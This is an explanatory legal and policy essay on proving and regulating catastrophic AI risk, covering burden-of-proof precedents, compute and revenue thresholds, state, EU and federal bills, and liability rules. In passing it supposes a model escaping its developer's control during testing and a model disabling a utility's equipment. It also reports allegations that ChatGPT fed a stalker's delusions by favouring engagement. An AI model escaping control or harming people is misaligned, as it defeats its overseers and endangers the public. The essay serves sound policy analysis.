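This method suits AI developers better than it suits CERN. Their field changes faster, their employees often own shares, and a court can study the failures in the misconfigured tests of 2026. But the method mainly helps a judge decide how much to discount a company's assurances. To estimate the risk, the judge still needs *b*, and experts disagree about its value. A sceptic who puts *b* at one in a million would leave the developer's figure unchanged, while a pessimist who puts it at one in ten would raise the overall risk to about one in 1,000. The judge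 should also examine the people raising the alarm, some of whom have built careers on doing so. Johnson was agnostic about whether a court should stop the collider.

### Suits to halt AI

Johnson listed "artificially intelligent machines" among the dangers that might bring such a case to court. In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who had failed to get AI safety bills through the state legislature, brought one in the same federal court in Hawaii. He asked the court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show that they were safe. He explains in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he wanted a pause rather than a permanent ban. OpenAI would have had to adopt measures it had endorsed, such as devoting 20% of its computing power to safety research.

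The judge dismissed Hunt's complaint in September 2025 but let him revise most of it (*Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2025). She held that the harms he described, such as lost jobs and misinformation, were too speculative and would affect him no differently from other residents. She also found that his expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake, and that removing OpenAI from Hawaii would not solve the problem while its competitors stayed. Hunt filed a new complaint and again asked for an immediate order, and on 9 October the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

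The point about competitors is the most troubling for anyone worried about AI as a whole. If five companies create a danger together, a suit against any one of them may fail because the other four would carry on. Stronger scientific evidence might not help, since plaintiffs face similar trouble over climate change, where the science is far more settled. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a climate suit by young people for lack of standing (Our Children's Trust, *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Grants Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

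A plaintiff who faces a specific threat is in a stronger position. In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe asked for an order against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. He had been in custody on four felony charges, including communicating bomb threats, and was about to be released, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), her lawyers argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to put user engagement above all else. Doe can name the person she fears, and an order about his use of ChatGPT might protect her even if every other chatbot stayed online.

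In the blackout example, the best plaintiff would therefore be an electric utility whose own equipment the model had disabled in a test. The utility would still have to show that an attack was likely, and few experts would say that it was. Hunt might also have done better in a state court, because the constitutional limits on standing apply only to federal courts.

Judges can be wary of discussing extinction even when nobody is asking them to prevent it. During the 2026 trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI, the judge barred an expert witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, from discussing extinction or catastrophe, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). OpenAI had asked her to exclude his testimony, although The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court after its CEO co-signed* points out that the company's chief executive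 had signed the same 2023 statement on extinction risk as Russell. The ruling is weak evidence of whether such testimony is sound, since the case was about OpenAI's duties as a charity.

### What a regulator has to show

A regulator can act without a personal injury as long as a statute authorizes it to, and the wording of that statute largely determines how much evidence the regulator needs.

In the early 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol step by step. The Clean Air Act let the agency restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Makers of lead additives argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, and at first they won. A three-judge panel wanted factual proof that lead from cars caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl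 Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975).

The full D.C. Circuit reversed that decision the next year in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The majority held that the agency could assess a risk and, if it was significant, act before the harm occurred. The court let the EPA draw its conclusion from the combined evidence of laboratory results, surveys of lead in people's blood, and a plausible account of how lead got from exhaust pipes into children, even though no single study was decisive. Judge Skelly Wright also wrote that danger depends on severity as well as probability, so a less likely harm can justify the same action as a more likely one if it is severe enough.

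*Ethyl* is therefore good authority for letting regulation grow with the believed size of a harm. Later evidence also supported the EPA. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third.

The Supreme Court was stricter in 1980. Benzene, an industrial solvent, causes leukaemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to one, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits* describes. OSHA had little evidence of harm at 10 parts. It reasoned that because nobody had found a safe level for a substance that causes cancer, it should set the lowest limit industry could achieve. In effect, industry had to prove that a higher level was safe.

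The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on workplace benzene exposure in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). No opinion had a majority, but the leading one, by Justice Stevens, required OSHA to find a significant risk before setting a standard (Washington Legal Foundation, 2020). OSHA had to show that such a risk was more likely than not. Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in 1,000 chance of dying from petrol fumes significant.

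He allowed OSHA to act without certainty, using cautious assumptions that erred towards protecting workers too much, as long as reputable scientists supported them. In 1987 the agency estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, against about ten at one part per million, and it adopted the limit the Court had rejected. The demand for evidence produced a better-supported rule, but workers waited seven years for it.

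Stevens's second example is close to some forecasts about AI. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated a 1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is rapid. If that risk were spread evenly, each person would have at least a one in 1,000 chance of being killed. If progress is slow, the figure falls to about one in 12,500. But a regulator could hardly rely on a survey of opinions alone, and would also need evidence about what models can do and how well the safeguards work.

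In both cases, the courts were interpreting particular statutes, so legislators can choose either approach for AI. They would have to state their choice clearly, because since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) courts decide for themselves what a statute means, whereas the court in *Ethyl* gave great weight to the EPA's own reading of the law. Judges still tend to accept an agency's predictions about uncertain science.

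### The precautionary principle

Many countries have endorsed the idea behind *Ethyl* as a general principle. At a United Nations conference in 1992, they adopted the Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This is a modest claim, since hardly anyone insists on full certainty. Activists and scholars who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went further, saying that those who propose a risky activity should have to prove it is safe.

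European Union law includes the precautionary principle. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), a European court upheld a ban on feeding animals an antibiotic whose use might have made human infections harder to treat. The court accepted incomplete evidence of the risk but said that regulators may not act on a purely hypothetical one.

Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the stronger version of the precautionary principle contradicts itself. It forbids genetically modified crops because they might damage the environment, but it also forbids banning them because a ban might leave people hungry. The principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

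Restricting lead in gasoline led to a new hazard. Refiners replaced much of the lead with a chemical called MTBE, which also reduced smog. *MTBE* (McGarity, 2004) recounts that by the end of the 1990s the chemical had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the United States. Holding back the grid model could likewise leave the grid less safe.

McGarity draws a different lesson. He identifies five points at which Congress or the EPA could have prevented the MTBE crisis or made it much smaller. On his account, officials needed to be more careful about the substitute, and few people would want lead back in gasoline. Defenders of precaution also say that false alarms are rare. A 2013 report by the European Environment Agency examined 88 supposed cases of needless regulation and found only four clear ones. That is useful evidence about chemicals and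 pollution but weaker evidence about AI, where the main loss from a mistaken restriction would be discoveries and services that never appear, which nobody records.

Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. Regulators should take a very bad outcome seriously even if it is unlikely, partly because people tend to ignore remote dangers. When regulators cannot estimate its probability, they may sometimes choose the policy with the least bad worst case. But they must look for the cheapest effective precaution and check that it doesn't create a catastrophic risk of its own. For AI, this would favour tests and security over a general halt, unless a halt would sacrifice little. People who expect AI to cure major diseases, or who fear that a less careful country would take the lead, will say that a halt could itself be catastrophic.

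### Who should have to prove what

When the evidence is evenly balanced, whoever has the burden of proof loses. This would happen if half the experts put the yearly chance of a blackout at one in 500 and half at one in 100,000, neither group was more convincing, and the law treated a one in 1,000 chance as significant.

| Legal approach | Who has to prove it | Likely result for the grid model |
|---|---|---|
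| Injunction in federal court | The person who fears the harm | The developer may release it |
| Statute worded and read as in *Ethyl* | The regulator | The regulator may restrict it |
| Statute read as in the benzene case | The regulator | The regulator may restrict it only if it can rely on the more worried experts |
| Approval before sale, as for new medicines | The developer | The developer must wait |

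Approval before sale works for medicines partly because a company can run a trial with several thousand patients and measure the side effects. No trial could show that an AI model will not contribute to a rare disaster, so a law requiring such proof would ban frontier models without legislators openly deciding to ban them. If regulators instead had to prove the danger, they would need evidence that mostly the developers hold.

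Legislators could require the developer to run specified tests and hand over the results, and require the regulator to show that the results justify a restriction. If the developer refused to test, the regulator could assume the worst credible result. Developers would then have less reason to avoid learning about their models' risks, because ignorance would no longer protect them. Bills that would let a government block a model divide these duties in different ways.

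Irreversibility is a good reason to restrict an activity on weaker evidence, provided that people will learn something by waiting. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, and a year of use on its own servers would reveal whether the model is dangerous. Publishing a safe model is worth $200 million to society now, or $160 million after a year's delay. Publishing a dangerous one does $1 billion of damage, because nobody can recall the copies. If the chance of danger is 10%, publishing now has an expected value of $80 million, while waiting a year and publishing only if the model is safe has an expected value of $144 million.

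Waiting is better here whenever the chance of danger is above about 4%. If the developer could withdraw the model after the first $100 million of damage, the threshold would rise to about 29%. A regulator should therefore need less evidence to delay publishing a model's weights than to delay a service that the company can switch off. Both thresholds are far below the "more likely than not" standard of an ordinary lawsuit.

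The calculation reverses if nobody learns anything during the year, because the delay then costs $40 million whenever the model is safe and leaves the decision just as hard. Any restriction based on weak evidence should therefore have an end date and a list of tests to complete by then. Delay can also cause irreversible harm if the model would have helped engineers prevent a blackout in the meantime.

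## Writing duties that grow with risk into statutes

A legislature that requires tests before a model's release has to decide which developers must run them. It could hardly write a law for every model with more than a one in 1,000 chance of causing a blackout, because experts would disagree about which models those were. Legislators therefore use stand-ins for risk that are easier for officials to check than a probability. The main ones are the computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue, the model's test results, and harm that has already happened.

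### What the stand-ins measure

| Stand-in | What it measures | What it misses | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used to train the model | Small models with dangerous skills, and gains from better training methods | Stop just below the limit, or train a small model to imitate a large one |
| Revenue | The company's size and ability to pay for compliance | Well-funded companies with nothing to sell yet | Put off sales |
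| Tested capabilities | What the model can do in a particular test | Dangers nobody tested for | Choose easy tests, or test half-heartedly |
| Actual harm | Deaths, injuries and damage | Near misses, and disasters that have not happened yet | Hide the model's role, or settle quietly |

Training compute is popular with legislators because a developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model, and because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. But the connection between compute and capability weakens over time. Suppose better methods reduce the computation needed for any given skill by two-thirds each year. If it takes 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train a model that can attack a power grid in 2026, it will take fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ in 2029. A law that still applied only above 10²⁶ would not cover the 2029 model.

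The limit may also need to rise. By 2029 utilities may have repaired the weaknesses that the 2026 model could exploit, and a low limit would then burden many harmless models. Officials therefore need the power to raise or lower it.

A developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. Legislators use revenue thresholds mainly to spare small companies the cost of compliance, which is reasonable for paperwork. But a start-up that has spent billions on training and sells nothing can build a model as dangerous as those of its larger rivals. It also has less to lose in a lawsuit, so revenue thresholds tend to exempt the companies that liability deters least.

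Test results are the most direct measure of the danger. A law could, for example, require stronger security for any model that completes every stage of a simulated grid attack. But developers usually know best how to bring out their models' abilities, and a law that adds duties after a bad result gives them a reason not to try very hard.

These weaknesses matter less if the law uses each stand-in for a suitable purpose. Lawmakers can use compute to determine who has to run tests, the results to determine which safeguards a model needs, and actual harm to determine who pays compensation. The American state laws so far rely on compute and revenue, and mostly let the developer decide what its test results require.

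### California and New York

California first tried a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and they could not have released a model that posed such a risk. The duty of care would have grown with the danger, much as it does in negligence cases.

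Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not anyone was using a model in a risky setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold he had criticised but dropped the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

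SB 53 has two tiers of duties. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report about the model when releasing it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A developer that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident.

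The legislature's statement that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" is in the law's findings, which explain why the legislature acted but impose no duties. The duties increase once, when a developer's revenue passes $500 million. After that, the law requires no additional safeguards for a model ten times more dangerous unless the developer's own framework calls for them.

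Suppose the developer of the model that can attack a power grid sincerely estimates the chance of an attack at one in 100,000. Under SB 53, it can write a framework that allows release at that level of risk, publish it and release the model. The state can act if the developer breaks its framework or misleads the public about the danger, but not over a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 therefore mostly holds developers to their own risk estimates, and those that estimate the least risk can promise the fewest precautions.

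The law's definition of a catastrophic risk may not cover this model. The definition lists a few ways in which a model might cause the harm, including expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The attack on the grid would fit the definition if the attacker gave one instruction and left the model to do the rest, but it might not if he directed each step, since he would then arguably be overseeing it.

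The penalties are also small for companies of this size. In an earlier example, three months of testing would have cost the developer $60 million in profit. If the developer had promised those tests in its framework and then skipped them, the fine could not exceed $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general could seek it. The developer might lose far more later if the broken promise were used as evidence in a negligence suit or a shareholders' suit against its directors. A plaintiff could also cite the sentence about proportional care to argue that the state expects more than the bare minimum from frontier developers.

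New York made a similar change within a single bill. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to replace much of it with language close to California's and drop the prohibition. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, whereas California usually gives them 15 days. New York also set up an office to oversee developers and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. These duties begin in January 2027.

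Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute.

SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have made someone decide afterwards whether a risk had been unreasonable, though neither required anyone to agree on a probability in advance. Developers disliked that uncertainty, and the laws that were eventually enacted avoid it by requiring much less.

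### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold and requires more of developers above it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", roughly a danger large enough to affect the whole EU market or the public at large. The developer must notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this category because of its abilities or number of users, and can raise or lower the threshold.

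The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. It also provides for an industry code of practice whose safety measures must be proportionate to both. This is much closer to a duty that grows with danger than anything in California's law.

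It also brings back the disagreement about probability. The developer makes the first estimate, but the Commission's AI Office can demand information, evaluate the model itself and require better safeguards. If the developer puts the probability at one in 100,000 and the office's scientific advisers put it at one in 500, the office has to choose. It can then restrict or recall the model and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be up to $600 million, ten times the profit at stake in the three months of testing.

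Compensation in Europe depends on other laws. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It treats software as a product even if customers only use it over the internet, so European courts will not have to decide that question, which OpenAI and its opponents are disputing in California. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts may presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and the technology's complexity makes proving it excessively difficult.

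That standard can rise with the danger. The directive's preamble says the public is entitled to especially high levels of safety from products such as life-sustaining medical devices, because their failure would be so harmful. A court could apply the same reasoning to a model that can shut off power to such devices.

However, the directive would not cover most of the losses from a blackout. The family of the man on the home ventilator could claim, and a criminal's part in the attack would not reduce what a developer owed them for a defective model. The electric utility could not claim for its transformer, because the directive does not cover claims by companies or property used only for business. Both the utility and the closed shops would have to prove fault under national law.

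The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made such claims easier. It would have let courts order developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and presume in some cases that a developer's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Just below and just above the line

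The Future of Life Institute's model bill for American states would make liability depend mainly on harm. The developer of a frontier model would be strictly liable if the harm included at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness for at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Only the developer would need to estimate the probability of such harm beforehand.

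The bill also uses compute to decide who is covered. It applies to any company that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and controls a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) instead summarizes the bill as limited to models trained with that much compute. Because the bill's text applies the threshold to the company, a frontier developer could not escape by training a small model to imitate a large one. But a start-up that had never trained a large model would not be covered, even if its small model was equally dangerous.

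Suppose a frontier model helps a criminal poison drinks at a music festival, 99 people die, and courts would award $5 million for each death. If the developer took reasonable care and the model had no defect, it owes nothing, but it would owe $500 million if one more person died. The families of the first 99 victims would then no longer have to prove that anyone was careless.

A legislature could reduce this jump by making a careful developer pay a share of the damages that rises with the number of deaths, such as 50% for 50 deaths and 99% for 99. The hundredth death would then cost the developer about $10 million. But if only one person died, the family would receive only 1% of their damages from a careful developer, and it would be hard to explain to them why the number of other victims should matter.

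The bill totals the deaths attributed to a developer over any 12-month period. Two accidents that each killed 60 people would together cross the threshold if they happened 11 months apart, but not 13. After the first accident, the victims' families might wait a year to learn which rule applied to them. They would still have time to sue, because the bill gives them six years from when they discover the injury.

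Counting over a year also makes a model's popularity matter as much as its danger. If a model has a billion users and its medical advice kills one in every 10 million of them in a year, 100 people die and the developer is strictly liable. If another model has 10 million users and its advice kills one in every 200,000, the 50 deaths fall below the threshold, although that model is 50 times more dangerous to each user. A bill about catastrophes could therefore cover ordinary medical answers if enough people relied on them. This might be fair to the victims, but it would again raise Ramakrishnan's worry that strict liability makes widely used models less helpful.

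The bill's threshold for critical infrastructure is significant disruption, which it does not define with a number. A regional blackout would surely qualify, so the family of the man on the ventilator could recover without proving negligence, even if nobody else died. If the same attacker had cut off 2,000 homes for an hour, a court might decide that the disruption was not significant, and the family would have to prove negligence. Even after a regional blackout, shops that lost a day's sales would also have to argue that their losses count, since the bill does not say whether "catastrophic harm" includes purely financial losses.

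The bill would usually apply however the model came to do the damage. It covers development and training as well as release, so it would apply to a model that escaped during testing, which product law probably would not. For models whose weights the developer has published, it covers only reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release. In those cases a plaintiff would have to argue that the developer should have foreseen the harm, but not that it had been careless.

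The bill has no insurance requirement, so a developer with $5 billion in assets would still have little reason to take more care to prevent a $200 billion disaster than a $10 billion one. It partly makes up for this by letting victims collect their full damages from any frontier developer that contributed to the model. Below its threshold, the bill leaves existing claims in place. The Future of Life Institute has published a second model bill on product liability, meant to address developers' argument that product laws do not apply to them.

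### Federal liability bills

The Trump administration also favours liability, but under existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. It also reports that some legal experts doubt those laws are strong enough, partly because it is unsettled whether the developer or the user is liable for what a model does. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an AI agent acting on its own.

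Two proposals in Congress would fill some of these gaps. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. It would make developers pay for harm their agents caused even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the draft's purpose as making it easier for third parties to sue. The blackout victims might face a dispute over whether the model had acted as an agent or only advised the attacker.

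Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a narrower bill about hacking. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable. The bill could cover an attack on a power grid, but not a model's help in making a biological weapon.

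Reports differ on how careless a developer would have to be to face liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), published before the bill's text, describes Hawley's plan as making companies liable for "reckless" design. Stanciuc describes the bill as covering developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The difference matters when people disagree about the danger. An executive who honestly put the chance of an attack at one in 100,000 would probably not be reckless, but a court could still find the limits on the model unreasonable. At the hearing Roll Call covered, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to avoid such questions by adopting strict liability.

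Earlier drafts took different approaches. A 2025 bill sponsored by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin would make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would create a duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

### Federal rules before release

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed federal attempt to tie duties to size. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, and the House sent it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish and follow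 a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Developers that reach $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation.

A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending conditions, so a start-up that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier. Officials could raise but not lower the limits on compute, revenue and spending. The bill requires them to consider improvements in training methods, but these are mainly a reason to lower the compute limit.

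The fines are more serious than California's because they can grow each day. A developer that ignored its framework for 90 days to skip the three months of testing could owe $90 million, more than the $60 million it saved.

The bill would require the largest developers to have a verification organisation judge whether their safeguards were "acceptable". Safeguards would be acceptable if they made the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The verifier would therefore have to make the same estimates that experts disagree about.

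The definition is also weaker than the Hand formula. Suppose the grid model would bring $150 million of benefits and carries an expected $100 million of harm. A $5 million safeguard would remove most of that harm. A jury applying Hand's formula would require the safeguard. Under the bill's definition, the model is acceptable without it, because the benefits exceed the risk. A verifier who believed AI would soon cure major diseases could accept an enormous danger. The bill's drafters could fix this by also requiring any safeguard that reduced the expected harm by more than it cost.

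King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving technical standards to these organisations, because good practice changes so quickly. This is an advantage over a statute that lists particular tests. But a developer could look for a verifier that shared its optimism. To guard against this, the bill requires officials to approve each verifier's methods. They must also revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to have unacceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had warned about the problem and the developer ignored the warning.

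The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The first order could last 45 days and later ones 90 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. The bill defines such a risk as one that is "present or impending", so the Secretary could act before an attack was close. For example, a model that gave criminals a material chance of causing a blackout next year might qualify today.

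Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have led talks on a separate bill, but they had published no text by mid-September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could then go to court. This duty could require a great deal or very little, depending on whether courts judged the developer's precautions or only its intentions.

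Anthropic's draft AI bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October, would let a judge in Washington halt a model only if the risk was imminent and catastrophic, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and warn it within 72 hours of finding such a risk. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

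The grid model could easily do more than $1 billion of damage, so the case would depend on the word "imminent". If half the experts put the yearly chance of an attack at one in 500 and half at one in 100,000, a judge might well decide no attack was imminent by either estimate. The government would then lose, even though the expected harm might be large enough to justify months of safeguards.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. The draft could have this effect even though Congress has not yet passed a law designed for blocking models, because courts sometimes treat a narrow power as a sign that Congress did not intend a broader one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI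 safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic told critics it would revise the draft.

| Proposal | Latest known stage | Whose estimate of the risk matters | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, 7 October | Nobody's; harm is the trigger | Injured people, in court |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced by 1 October | The court's, when it judges the limits on hacking | Prosecutors and people who sue |
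| FRONTIER Act | In House committees since 23 July | The developer's, then a licensed verifier's; the Commerce Secretary's in an emergency | The Commerce Secretary, the US attorney general and states that opt in |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Under negotiation in September, no text | The government's, subject to challenge in court | The government |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked 16 October, under revision | A judge's, after a warning from an evaluator | The government, through the court |

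### Whether state laws survive

Under the doctrine of pre-emption, federal law overrides state law when Congress says so or when the two conflict. Developers want a single national rule because complying with fifty different ones is expensive. The argument for letting states set their own rules is stronger than usual for AI, because nobody knows which stand-in for risk works best, and states that try different ones may find out.

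A federal right to sue, such as the one in the CLAIM Act, can exist alongside state claims unless Congress decides otherwise. Rules for developers are more likely to displace state law. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and Anthropic's draft would override some of them. The Trump America AI Act would override certain state rules but allow states to provide stronger protections than the federal law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

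The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this provision is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. An earlier draft from Trahan and her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The summary of the July bill mentions no time limit.

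The FRONTIER Act could leave some developers with fewer duties than they have now. Suppose a company trains a model above the compute limit, earns $600 million a year and has spent $700 million on AI over three years. California requires it to publish and follow a safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would be too small to need a framework, and California could apparently no longer require one. If officials later raised the compute limit to 10²⁷, developers below that figure would have no duties under the federal act, and states could not impose those duties themselves.

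An end date like the one in the June draft would reduce this danger, because Congress would have to look at the evidence again before extending the override. Congress could also limit the override to companies that have to meet a comparable federal rule.

The FRONTIER Act would not override generally applicable state laws, which should include negligence law. It is less certain whether a state law based on the Future of Life Institute's model bill would survive, because the bill applies only to AI, but it concerns compensation rather than reports or audits. So a state that could no longer require a safety plan could probably still make the developer pay for the blackout.
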